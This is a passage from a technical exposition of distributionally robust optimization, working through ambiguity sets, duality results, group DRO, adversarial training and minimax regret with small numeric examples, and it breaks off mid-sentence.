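A Bayesian who has no idea how the next hospital will differ from the old ones must still assign probabilities to the possible differences, and the predictions depend on those probabilities. DRO replaces this prior with a distance measure and a radius, which define its ambiguity set, the ball of distributions over which it takes the worst case.

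DRO also differs from the Bayesian approach in how it treats unknown probabilities. In the Bayesian clinic, only the average pneumonia rate affected the treatment, not the uncertainty about it. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, people can bet on a color from an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls, or from an urn with an unknown mix of the two. A Bayesian with no reason to favor either color gives every bet a 50% chance of winning, but many people prefer the known urn. A worst-case rule also favors the known urn, because the unknown one might contain no balls of the chosen color. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) cites such findings in support of the worst-case criterion. They are evidence that people dislike unknown probabilities, though a Bayesian can reply that this dislike is a mistake.

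### The inclusion guarantee

The main argument for DRO is a guarantee with a one-line proof. Let $\mathcal P$ be the ambiguity set and $P$ the true distribution in use. If $P\in\mathcal P$, then for every model $\theta$

$$R_P(\theta)\ \le\ \max_{P'\in\mathcal P}R_{P'}(\theta),$$

because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any member.

The inequality holds for every model at once, including one that the developer picks after seeing the data. In ordinary training, the chosen model's training loss tends to be lower than its true risk. With DRO, the chosen model's true risk is at most the optimal value of the training problem. If the ball contains $P$ with probability 95% over the random sample, this bound holds with probability at least 95%, regardless of the number of parameters in the model.

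The reason for the gap between $P$ and the data also doesn't matter. Sampling error and distribution shift both use up part of the radius, and the bound holds as long as the total fits. (Theory can supply a radius for sampling error, whereas a radius for shift takes judgment about the new population.)

The guarantee is only an upper bound. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) notes that the DRO solution has the smallest such bound but is not guaranteed to beat ERM on a shift that isn't the worst case.

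### From an inventory problem to balls around the data

Herbert Scarf usually gets the credit for the first problem of this type, in 1958. A shop must order stock before it knows the demand $D$, and it knows only the mean and variance of $D$. Suppose that the mean is 100, the standard deviation is 20, and the shop orders 100 units. The shortage is

$$\max(D-100,\,0)=\tfrac12\big(|D-100|+(D-100)\big).$$

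The second term averages to zero, and the average of $|D-100|$ cannot exceed the standard deviation, so the expected shortage is at most 10 under every distribution with these moments. It is exactly 10 when demand is equally likely to be 80 or 120. Scarf's shop chooses the order with the best worst-case expected result over these distributions.

Jitka Dupačová and others extended the idea to other moments from the 1960s on. Separately, Allen Soyster (1973) dropped probabilities and guarded against the worst single outcome in a set, which can be very cautious. Kuhn and colleagues explain that sets based on moments have a different weakness, because very different distributions can share the same moments. The coin flip between 80 and 120 stays in Scarf's set even if a thousand days of sales data make it clearly implausible.

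This led researchers to use balls of distributions around the data, with a radius that can shrink as data accumulate. Georg Pflug and David Wozabal used a ball based on transport costs for portfolio selection in 2007, and Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues introduced balls based on reweighting in 2013. In *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn turned many transport-based problems with continuous data into finite convex programs, which standard software can solve. Kuhn and colleagues published a survey of about 190 pages in 2024.

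### Reweighting the observed cases

It helps to imagine an adversary who sees the model and picks the distribution in the ball with the highest risk. In the first main type of ball, the adversary may only change the weights of the training cases. If case $i$ has weight $p_i$ instead of $1/n$, the phi-divergence from the data is

$$D_\varphi(P,\hat P_n)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi(np_i),$$

where $\varphi$ is a convex function with $\varphi(1)=0$. The choice $\varphi(s)=(s-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence, and $\varphi(s)=s\log s-s+1$ gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

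With the chi-square divergence, it is convenient to write $p_i=(1+u_i)/n$, so that $u_i$ is the relative change in the weight of case $i$. The changes must average to zero, none can be below $-1$, and the radius $\varepsilon$ limits the average of $u_i^2$. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on case $i$, with mean $\bar\ell$ and variance $V$ over the sample. The adversary's gain is then

$$\sum_i p_i\ell_i-\bar\ell=\frac1n\sum_i u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\le\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt V\le\sqrt{\varepsilon V}.$$

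The first inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, with equality when $u_i$ is proportional to $\ell_i-\bar\ell$. So the adversary raises each weight in proportion to how far its loss is above average.

For example, take four patients with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, and a radius of 0.1. The mean loss is 0.400 and the variance is 0.125. The worst case is therefore $0.400+\sqrt{0.1\times0.125}\approx0.512$, with these weights:

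| Loss | Original weight | Relative change $u_i$ | Adversary's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.250 | −0.268 | 0.183 |
| 0.2 | 0.250 | −0.179 | 0.205 |
| 0.3 | 0.250 | −0.089 | 0.228 |
| 1.0 | 0.250 | +0.537 | 0.384 |

The formula is exact as long as all the weights are non-negative, which holds here up to a radius of about 1.39. At a radius of 3, the adversary can put all the weight on the fourth patient, so the worst case is 1, and the formula's 1.012 is only an upper bound.

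For other divergences and larger radii, a dual problem gives the answer. Kuhn and colleagues prove that, if $\varepsilon>0$ and $\varphi$ is continuous at 1, the worst case over reweightings of the sample equals

$$\inf_{\eta,\ \lambda\ge0}\ \eta+\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_i\lambda\,\varphi^*\!\Big(\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}\Big),\qquad \varphi^*(t)=\sup_{s\ge0}\,\{ts-\varphi(s)\}.$$

This replaces $n$ unknown weights with two numbers. For the chi-square ball, Duchi and Namkoong solve for $\lambda$ and are left with one:

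$$\inf_\eta\ \eta+\sqrt{1+\varepsilon}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)^2}.$$

Only losses above the threshold $\eta$ count. With the four patients and a radius of 0.1, the threshold is $-0.72$, so all four losses count. At a radius of 2, the threshold is about 0.18, so the first patient's loss no longer counts, and the worst case is 0.898. Duchi and Namkoong conclude that protection against these shifts is the same as good performance on the tail, i.e., the cases with the highest losses.

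Reweighting can represent a change in the mix of patients, and nobody has to name the groups in advance. If a group's share of the data changes from $\alpha$ to $\beta$ and nothing else changes, the chi-square divergence is

$$\frac{(\beta-\alpha)^2}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

A radius of 0.1 therefore lets a group grow from 10% of the patients to 19.5%. Making a rare group common takes a much larger radius than making a common group rare. Suppose that the X-rays from Mount Sinai (34.2% with pneumonia) and the NIH (1.2%) differed only in how common pneumonia was. A ball around the Mount Sinai data needs a radius of 0.48 to include the NIH rate, but a ball around the NIH data needs a radius of 9.2 to include the Mount Sinai rate, because the adversary must weight the few positive cases 28.5 times as heavily.

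Reweighting the sample cannot add inputs that are missing from it. If a model is trained only on daytime images, chi-square and Kullback-Leibler balls of any radius contain only distributions over those images, so the model gets no protection at night. Some other divergences, such as total variation, let the adversary put a little probability on unseen inputs regardless of their distance from the data, though users often exclude this possibility.

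The same limitation affects the inclusion guarantee. If the inputs are continuous, such as blood pressure, the true distribution is not confined to the $n$ values in the sample, so its chi-square divergence from the data is infinite. Kuhn and colleagues therefore restrict the direct argument to discrete distributions. Duchi and Namkoong instead center the ball on the population behind the training data and treat the optimization over sample weights as an estimate of the population problem. The bound then covers every distribution in that ball, up to an estimation error that shrinks as the sample grows.

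### Moving cases at a cost

In a Wasserstein ball, the adversary may move the training cases to new places but pays for the distance. Each case carries probability $1/n$, and the adversary can send it to one destination or spread it over several. Let $P_i$ be the distribution of the destinations of case $z_i$, and let $c(z,z_i)\ge0$ be the cost of moving a unit of probability from $z_i$ to $z$. The result is the distribution $P=\frac1n\sum_iP_i$. The adversary solves

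$$v(\varepsilon)=\sup_{P_1,\dots,P_n}\ \frac1n\sum_i\mathbb E_{z\sim P_i}\ell(\theta,z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb E_{z\sim P_i}c(z,z_i)\le\varepsilon.$$

(We use a supremum instead of a maximum because the adversary can sometimes only approach the worst case.) If $c$ is the distance between cases, the set of allowed distributions is a ball in the ordinary Wasserstein distance. If $c$ is the squared distance, the set is a ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in the 2-Wasserstein distance.

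The unknowns are whole distributions, but a dual problem reduces them to a single number. The derivation has four steps:

1. Choose a price $\lambda\ge0$ per unit of cost. For any plan within the budget, adding $\lambda$ times the unspent budget cannot lower the total, so the expected loss is at most

$$\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb E_{z\sim P_i}\big[\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda c(z,z_i)\big].$$

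2. An average is never larger than the highest value that enters it. Each expectation is therefore at most $\sup_z[\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda c(z,z_i)]$.

3. The resulting bound holds for every price, so the lowest one also holds:

$$v(\varepsilon)\le\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\ \lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_i\sup_z\big[\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda c(z,z_i)\big].$$

4. The two sides are equal if $\varepsilon>0$ and $v$ is finite. Mixing two plans averages both their losses and their costs, so $v$ is a concave function of the budget. A concave function has a straight line above it that touches it at $\varepsilon$, with some slope $\lambda$. A plan with cost $b$ then has a loss of at most $v(\varepsilon)+\lambda(b-\varepsilon)$. Subtracting $\lambda b$ and taking the best plan case by case shows that, at this price, the right-hand side in step 3 is at most $v(\varepsilon)$.

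The training problem now splits into $n$ separate searches, one for each training case. The goal of each search is to find the nearby case with the highest loss minus the penalty for moving away from the original.

The worst case is infinite if the loss grows too fast. Suppose that the only training case is at 0, the cost is the distance and the loss is $z^2$. Putting probability $\varepsilon/r$ at a distance $r$ costs exactly $\varepsilon$ and gives an expected loss of $\varepsilon r$, which has no limit as $r$ grows. Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with I.I.D. Structure*, state the growth condition for general costs. The worst case is finite if, for some constant $C$ and some reference point $z_0$,

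$$\ell(\theta,z)\le C\,\big(1+c(z,z_0)\big)\quad\text{for all }z.$$

So the squared loss needs a squared distance. If the loss grows strictly more slowly than the cost, some distribution attains the worst case, under mild conditions on the continuity of the loss and the shape of the cost. If the two grow at the same rate, there may be no worst distribution. With one training case at 0 and a loss of $\max(z-1,0)$, the adversary can bring the expected loss arbitrarily close to $\varepsilon$ by moving ever smaller probability ever further away, but no distribution reaches $\varepsilon$. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe such a case.

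Rui Gao and Anton Kleywegt show in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) that when a worst-case distribution exists for $n$ training cases, there is one with at most $n+1$ points. In this distribution, at most one training case splits in two, and each of the others moves whole or stays where it is. Earlier proofs gave bounds of $n+3$ and then $n+2$ points.

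The split occurs when the budget runs out partway through moving a point. Suppose a classifier is right about four patients, whose distances from its decision boundary are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. The adversary may move patients by 0.2 on average, a total of 0.8, and a patient on the boundary counts as an error. The adversary causes the most errors by moving the nearest patients first. Moving the first two to the boundary uses 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 is enough to move only 80% of the third patient's weight. The worst-case error rate is therefore $(1+1+0.8)/4=70\%$, although the classifier makes no errors on the training data. The dual gives the same value at a multiplier of 2, where the penalty for moving the third patient equals the error gained: $2\times0.2+(0.8+0.4+0+0)/4=0.7$.

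A Wasserstein ball can thus contain inputs that nobody has seen, and it can include continuous distributions, so the inclusion guarantee applies to it directly. Which shifts fit inside depends on the cost:

| Change | Chi-square or Kullback-Leibler ball | Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|
| A group in the data becomes more common | Yes, and the distance between groups is irrelevant | Yes, at a cost of the share moved times the distance |
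| New inputs close to the old ones | No | Yes |
| New inputs far from the old ones | No | Only for a small share of cases, unless the radius is large |
| A different label for the same input | Only if the sample contains that input with both labels | Yes, if changing a label has a finite cost |

The distance can be a poor guide to which changes are likely. Nightfall changes almost every pixel, so a night image is far from its daytime version in pixel-by-pixel distance. A ball large enough to include the night image also includes daytime images altered beyond recognition. When the ball is extremely large, the data stop mattering. For a portfolio problem, Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal proved in 2012 that as the Wasserstein ball grows, the best choice becomes splitting the money equally among all the assets.

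### The least favorable distribution

The worst-case distribution in these examples depends on the model, because the adversary chooses it after seeing the model. Under some conditions the order doesn't matter, and there is a pair $(\theta^*,P^*)$ such that $P^*$ is the worst distribution for $\theta^*$ and $\theta^*$ is the best model for $P^*$. Statisticians call $P^*$ the least favorable distribution. Kuhn and colleagues count its existence as an argument for DRO, since the robust model is then optimal for some distribution in the ball, rather than a compromise that is optimal for none of them.

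It also brings DRO closer to Bayesian learning. A Bayesian minimizes risk under the mean distribution $\bar P$, and so would consider $\theta^*$ optimal if their weights averaged out to $P^*$. DRO in effect chooses the mean distribution pessimistically, while a Bayesian derives it from a prior and data.

### When robustness is the same as a penalty

Regularization, which adds a penalty to the training loss, is much older in machine learning than DRO. The two often coincide, at least when the ball of distributions around the data is small.

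The four-patient example has already shown one case. For a chi-square ball, the worst-case risk is at most the average loss plus $\sqrt{\varepsilon V}$, a penalty on the spread of the losses. (The usual name is variance regularization, though the penalty is on the standard deviation.) Kuhn and colleagues extend this to other divergences. If the loss is bounded, and $\varphi$ is twice continuously differentiable near 1 with $\varphi'(1)=0$ and $\varphi''(1)=2$, then

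$$\max_{P:\,D_\varphi(P,\hat P_n)\le\varepsilon}R_P(\theta)=R_{\hat P_n}(\theta)+\sqrt{\varepsilon V(\theta)}+o(\sqrt\varepsilon).$$

The last term becomes negligible as the radius shrinks. The value 2 only sets the scale; for the Kullback-Leibler divergence the value is 1, which gives $\sqrt{2\varepsilon V}$. Total variation fails the condition because $\varphi(s)=\frac12|s-1|$ has a kink at 1. With a radius of 0.1, its adversary moves a weight of 0.1 from the patient with the lowest loss to the one with the highest, which raises the four-patient mean by $0.1\times0.9=0.09$. This increase is proportional to the radius rather than to its square root.

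The DRO version has two advantages over the explicit penalty. First, the worst-case risk is convex in $\theta$ whenever the loss is, whereas the penalized objective may be nonconvex, which can make it very hard to minimize. Second, the worst-case risk never falls when a patient's loss rises, because the weights cannot be negative. At a radius of 3, by contrast, slightly raising the first patient's loss would lower the penalized objective, because the four losses would become more equal.

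Wasserstein balls lead to a penalty on how fast the loss changes as a case moves. Suppose that the ball measures movement by the distance $\|z-z_i\|$ and that the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $\lambda=L$ in the dual, moving a case never raises the loss by more than the penalty $\lambda\|z-z_i\|$, so every inner search returns $\ell(\theta,z_i)$. The worst-case risk is therefore at most $R_{\hat P_n}(\theta)+\varepsilon L$. Kuhn and colleagues show that this bound is exact if the loss is convex in $z$ and $z$ can be any point in the space.

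For a linear model, this becomes a familiar penalty. Let the loss be $g(y\,\theta^\top x)$ with labels $y=\pm1$, where $g$ is convex and has a greatest slope of 1. The logistic loss $g(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$ is of this type, and so is the hinge loss $g(t)=\max(1-t,0)$. If the inputs can be anywhere in space and changing a label has infinite cost, then

$$\sup_{P:\,d_W(P,\hat P_n)\le\varepsilon}R_P(\theta)=R_{\hat P_n}(\theta)+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*,\qquad\|\theta\|_*=\max_{\|v\|\le1}\theta^\top v.$$

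The dual norm $\|\theta\|_*$ is the largest change in the score $\theta^\top x$ that moving $x$ a distance of 1 can cause. If distance is Euclidean, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of $\theta$. If distance is the largest change in any one feature, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute coefficients, as in the lasso. For $\theta=(3,-4)$ and a radius of 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 in the first case and 0.7 in the second.

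Because of the growth condition, the squared loss must be paired with the squared distance. With fixed labels and a ball of radius $\delta$ in the 2-Wasserstein distance, the worst-case root-mean-square error of a linear regression is its root-mean-square error on the training data plus $\delta\|\theta\|_*$. The adversary attains this worst case by moving the inputs of each training example a distance proportional to the example's error, in the direction that increases the error.

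These results help to explain why penalties work, and they let us interpret the strength of a penalty as a distance. But they also raise doubts about whether the adversary is realistic. With the logistic loss, the adversary approaches the worst case by moving a vanishing share of patients infinitely far away, where the loss is steepest. These patients determine the penalty, even though nobody expects to meet them. The results also make it harder to tell DRO apart from Bayesian methods. With a Gaussian prior, the peak of the posterior minimizes the logistic loss plus a squared Euclidean penalty. As the strength of the penalty varies, this yields essentially the same family of linear models as the Euclidean version of DRO.

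The equivalence is only approximate for neural networks. The loss is generally not convex in the input, so $\varepsilon L$ may be far too high, and calculating $L$ is itself hard. For a smooth loss and a small ball in the $p$-Wasserstein distance with $p>1$, Kuhn and colleagues give a first-order approximation instead. Under conditions on the loss's growth and gradients, the penalty is the radius times an average size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the case:

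$$\varepsilon\,\Big(\mathbb E_{\hat P_n}\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta,z)\|_*^{q}\Big)^{1/q},\qquad q=\frac p{p-1}.$$

### Tighter sets and the cost of computing them

Much recent work tries to remove implausible distributions from the ball without losing the true one. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) does this for capacity planning. A Wasserstein ball limits how far probability moves on average, but not how much more likely any single event becomes. If an extreme event has a probability of 0.1% and lies 10 units from the other cases, moving another 1% of the probability there makes the event 11 times as likely. The average distance moved is only 0.1, the same as if every case moved by 0.1. The paper adds a Kullback-Leibler term to the definition of the set to restrain such relative changes.

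Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, restrict the adversary further by dividing the space into regions and giving each its own transport budget. The dual then has one multiplier per region. They tested the method on placing two fire stations, each responsible for part of a city, using 100 simulated datasets of 100 incidents. The ordinary ball had a radius of 0.319, and the three regional budgets were 0.100, 0.195 and 0.109. Although the regional budgets add up to more than 0.319, they gave a lower true expected distance to incidents than the ordinary ball in 93% of the trials for one station and 68% for the other.

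Papagoudis and Boskos have no finite-sample guarantee yet. They set the budgets by simulation, assuming that the true distribution was a mixture of three known distributions with weights close to one third. They evaluated the placements on the distribution that had produced the data, so the improvement reflects better handling of sampling error, not of distribution shift.

Kharitenko and colleagues remove another kind of implausible distribution, in which draws that should be independent depend on each other. This matters when a loss depends on several future draws, such as the disturbances that hit a control system at successive times. If the draws are independent and identically distributed, an ordinary ball around their joint distribution is too large, because it lets the adversary coordinate them. In one of their examples, the loss is $\frac12(x_1-x_2)^2$, the reference distribution puts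 both draws at 0, and each draw has a squared-distance budget of $\rho$. The worst case is $\rho$ if the draws must be independent, but $2\rho$ if the adversary can coordinate them by setting $x_2=-x_1$.

The smaller set is not convex, so the usual dual fails. Kharitenko and colleagues replace it with a sequence of convex problems whose values approach the true value from above, and they prove that the gap vanishes if the loss is concave in the draws. This approach makes no difference for ordinary prediction, where the loss concerns one case at a time.

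Computation limits which sets people can use. Reweighting balls require modest computation. If the loss is convex in $\theta$, the dual is jointly convex in $\theta$, $\eta$ and $\lambda$, and Duchi and Namkoong note that gradient methods can also handle large datasets. Wasserstein balls are harder because every training case needs its own search for the worst nearby case. An exact finite convex program exists when the loss is the maximum of a few functions that are concave in $z$, but a neural network's loss rarely has this form.

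One alternative is to restrict the distributions to a finite set of points, which makes the adversary's problem a linear program. *First-order Methods for Variational Inequality Problems with Semi-Infinite Constraints* (2026) points out that rewriting a robust constraint this way makes the number of linear constraints grow very fast for Wasserstein sets. It develops first-order methods, which use gradients and avoid solving the full reformulation.

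## Min-max learning guards against named alternatives

Extra constraints can remove implausible distributions from a ball around the data, but some users don't need a ball. A hospital network that knows which clinics, patient groups or scanners its model's data will come from can list them and train the model to minimize the highest loss among them.

Min-max learning follows a rule that the statistician Abraham Wald developed from 1939 on for making decisions without probabilities. The rule is to choose the decision whose worst possible result is least bad. In the clinic where the pneumonia rate is either 10% or 30%, the expected loss is at most 0.9 if the next patient is treated and up to 2.7 if treatment is withheld. Under Wald's rule, the clinic should therefore treat the patient, however likely each rate is. DRO applies the same rule to all the distributions in a ball.

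The main advantage of a list is that it can allow very large changes without allowing absurd ones. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained hair-color classifiers on 162,770 photographs from CelebA, of which only 1,387 show blond men. Suppose such a classifier must also work for a population made up entirely of blond men. A chi-square ball around the training data needs a radius of about 116 to include that population. But a ball of that size also includes the equally weighted distribution over any other 1,387 photographs, so the adversary can pick blurred and mislabeled ones. A list of four groups (blond or dark hair, man or woman) prevents this because the adversary controls only the groups' shares, not the weight of each photograph.

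In return, the user has to know something about the coming change. The table shows what four kinds of adversary require.

| What the adversary chooses | What the user must know | A change outside the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One of the listed groups | The group of every training case | A scanner that appears in no group |
| A reweighting from a declared family | The family of weights | More smokers, if the weights depend only on age |
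| A small perturbation of each input | The kind and size of perturbation | A rotated image, if only small pixel changes count |
| Any distribution with certain averages | The averages, to within stated margins | Fever becoming a weaker sign of pneumonia |

### Picking a group

Group DRO divides the training data into $m$ groups and minimizes the highest of their average losses. With $\hat P_g$ for the empirical distribution of group $g$, and $\Delta_m$ for the set of non-negative weights that sum to 1, the objective is

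$$\min_\theta\max_{g}R_{\hat P_g}(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_{q\in\Delta_m}\sum_{g=1}^m q_g\,R_{\hat P_g}(\theta).$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. Every training case needs a group label, but the trained model can be used on new cases without one. Sagawa and colleagues define the groups by a shortcut they suspect the model will take. If water in the background predicts waterbirds in most training photographs, they make one group for each combination of bird type and background, including the rare combinations in which the shortcut fails.

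The form with weights leads to an algorithm that updates the weights and the model in turn:

1. Start with equal weights, $q_g=1/m$.
2. Draw a group $g$ at random and a training case from it, and compute the model's loss $\ell$ on that case.
3. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Move $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on that case, with the step scaled by $q_g$.
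5. Return to step 2.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With $\eta=0.5$ and both groups updated in every round, each round multiplies the ratio of the higher-loss group's weight to the other's by $e^{0.4}\approx1.49$. If the losses stayed the same, the higher-loss group would have 60% of the weight after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. In practice, the model improves on the group with more weight, often at the expense of the other, and the weights stop changing once the losses are equal.

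Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group in each round, could be unstable. They prove that, for convex losses, the gradual version's distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds. It takes less than 5% more time than ordinary training. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that it uses more data than necessary when there are many groups. With $m$ groups, it needs on the order of $m^2\log m/\epsilon^2$ cases to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, whereas later algorithms need on the order of $m\log m/\epsilon^2$, which is close to the theoretical minimum.

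A simpler alternative is to fix the weights in advance, for example by giving rare groups more weight. For convex losses, some fixed set of weights gives the group DRO solution, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For other losses, such weights may not exist. In a two-case example from Sagawa and colleagues, the min-max solution has a worst loss of 0.6, compared with 1.0 for every fixed weighting.

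If a large network fits every training case, all the group losses are zero, and the objective no longer distinguishes this network from one that ordinary training would produce. Group DRO then needs strong regularization to give a different result. Sagawa and colleagues also try adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size, because small groups are more prone to overfitting. With $C=1$, this adds 0.1 to the loss of a group of 100 cases and 0.01 to the loss of a group of 10,000.

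### Choosing a reweighting

A list of groups cannot express every change that a user might expect. Agarwal and Zhang let the adversary choose from a family $W$ of weight functions. Each function $w$ is non-negative and averages 1 over the training distribution $P_0$. The min-max objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_{w\in W}R_w(\theta),\qquad R_w(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim P_0}\big[w(z)\,\ell(\theta,z)\big].$$

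For example, if 20% of the training patients are over 70, a weight of 2 for them and 0.75 for everyone else raises their share to 40%. Group DRO corresponds to functions that are zero outside one group. A function that depends only on the inputs represents covariate shift, so the user can rule out changes in the relation between inputs and outputs. (In a chi-square ball around the whole data, the adversary can also change that relation, by giving more weight to the patients who had surprising outcomes.)

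The family can also describe decisions that the user is considering. Medical records show results only for the treatments that doctors gave. If doctors gave a drug to 25% of patients of some type and a new policy would give it to 50%, the records of patients of that type who got the drug need a weight of 2. Each candidate policy defines one weight function, and Agarwal and Zhang propose using their method to fit a single model of outcomes that is accurate under all the candidate policies.

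### Perturbing each input

Another kind of adversary leaves the mix of cases alone and alters every input slightly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trace this formulation back to Wald and write it as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ \ell\big(\theta,(x+\delta,y)\big)\Big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, such as all those that change no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. Minimizing this objective is called adversarial training.

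Because the maximum is inside the expectation, the limit on movement applies to each input separately. In the earlier example of four patients near a decision boundary, a Wasserstein adversary that could move them by 0.2 on average caused an error rate of 70%. If no patient can move by more than 0.2, only the nearest one, at a distance of 0.1, reaches the boundary, and the error rate is 25%.

For a linear model, the worst perturbation simply shifts each feature by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. For a neural network, Mądry and colleagues search for it with projected gradient descent:

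1. Start from a random perturbation in $S$.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the result lies outside $S$, replace it with the nearest perturbation inside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then train the network on the altered image with its original label.

If the true maximum inside the brackets is small, no allowed perturbation can fool the model. But the search may miss the maximum, because the loss is not a concave function of the input. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that similar searches won't find a much worse perturbation, though Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated ones could exist. The guarantee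 also doesn't cover perturbations outside $S$, so $\varepsilon$ has to match what an attacker or a faulty sensor can do.

### Matching known averages

A user may know neither the groups nor the perturbations but still trust certain averages. Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022), in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, let the adversary choose any joint distribution of inputs and labels that agrees with those averages:

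$$\min_h\max_{p\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb E_p\big[1-h(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \mathcal U=\{p:\ |\mathbb E_p\Phi(x,y)-\tau|\le\lambda\}.$$

The classifier assigns label $y$ to input $x$ with probability $h(y\mid x)$, so the expectation is its error rate. $\Phi$ is a list of features of a case, $\tau$ holds their averages in the training sample, and $\lambda$ holds a margin of error for each average.

For example, let $\Phi$ be 1 when fever and pneumonia agree (the patient has both or neither) and 0 otherwise. In a sample of 700 patients, they agree 80% of the time, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The minimax classifier diagnoses pneumonia exactly when there is a fever, and its error rate is between 17% and 23% for every distribution in the set. Fever can become much rarer or more common without affecting this guarantee.

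The classifier $h$ can be any rule, but the solution depends only on one coefficient per feature. The margins penalize the absolute values of the coefficients, so features with poorly estimated averages have less influence. Mazuelas and colleagues also prove that when an average falls outside its margin, the upper bound on the error rate rises by the distance outside the margin, multiplied by the size of that feature's coefficient. In the example the coefficient is 1. If fever and pneumonia agree only 70% of the time at a new hospital, the average falls 7 points outside its margin, and the bound rises from 23% to 30%, which equals the error rate there.

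Robust covariate-shift classifiers, which Liu and Ziebart introduced in 2014, also constrain averages. They fix the inputs to those of the new population and let the adversary choose only how the labels depend on them. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, show that with the log loss the predictions have the form

$$h(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\big\{\alpha(x)\,\mu^\top\Phi(x,y)\big\},\qquad \alpha(x)=\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{new}}(x)},$$

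where $\mu$ holds the coefficients. The classifier is less confident about inputs that were rare in training, because the training averages say little about their labels and leave the adversary more freedom. If the scores $\mu^\top\Phi$ of two diagnoses differ by 3, the higher one gets a probability of 95% when $\alpha=1$ but only 54% when $\alpha=0.05$.

This caution becomes a problem when patients who were rare in training are common in the new population. If they are 20 times as common there, $\alpha$ is 0.05, and the classifier gives them almost even odds. The usual correction for covariate shift gives each such training case a weight of 20, which lets a few cases dominate the training. Segovia-Martín and colleagues combine the two approaches by capping the weight. A cap of 4 raises $\alpha$ to 0.2, so the same scores give a probability of 65%. These methods handle only covariate shift,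 and they need either the ratio of the two input distributions or unlabeled inputs from the new population.

### From risk to regret

A worst case over risks includes losses that no model could avoid. Suppose that the lowest attainable risk is 0.4 in group A and 0.1 in group B, and that a developer can choose between two models:

| Model | Risk in A | Risk in B | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
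| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

Group DRO selects model 1, which lowers the risk in A by 0.02 and raises it in B by 0.23. A's risk cannot fall below 0.40, so neither can the worst risk, and the objective does not reward lowering B's risk below 0.40. The algorithm keeps increasing A's weight as long as B has the lower loss, even though A has no room for improvement.

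Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, minimizes the largest regret instead:

$$\min_\theta\max_k\ \text{Regret}_{P_k}(\theta).$$

This rule selects model 2. The group DRO algorithm can follow the same rule if we replace the loss in the exponent with the loss minus the group's lowest attainable loss. Under model 1 this difference is 0 for A and 0.25 for B, so B's weight now grows.

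*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairness argument for this, using patients who have had different medical tests. Extra tests can lower the best attainable loss but not raise it, as long as the model can ignore useless ones. Ordinary worst-group training may therefore concentrate on patients whose tests are uninformative and neglect those for whom better predictions are possible. But group A has the higher risk under both models, and a regulator who allows no group a risk above 0.41 can accept only model 1.

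### What Agarwal and Zhang proved

Agarwal and Zhang study minimax regret for the reweighting adversary, with $n$ training cases, losses between 0 and 1 and a finite family $W$. In their opening example, a forecaster predicts an outcome of 0 or 1 under squared loss, and the chance of a 1 can be from 50% to 100%. Minimax risk gives a forecast of 0.5, with a worst regret of 0.25, while minimax regret gives 0.75, with a worst regret of 0.0625. But 0.5 is the better forecast whenever the true chance is below 62.5%.

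Their main theorem concerns the model $\hat\theta$ that minimizes the worst regret on the training sample. With high probability, for every $w$ in the family at once,

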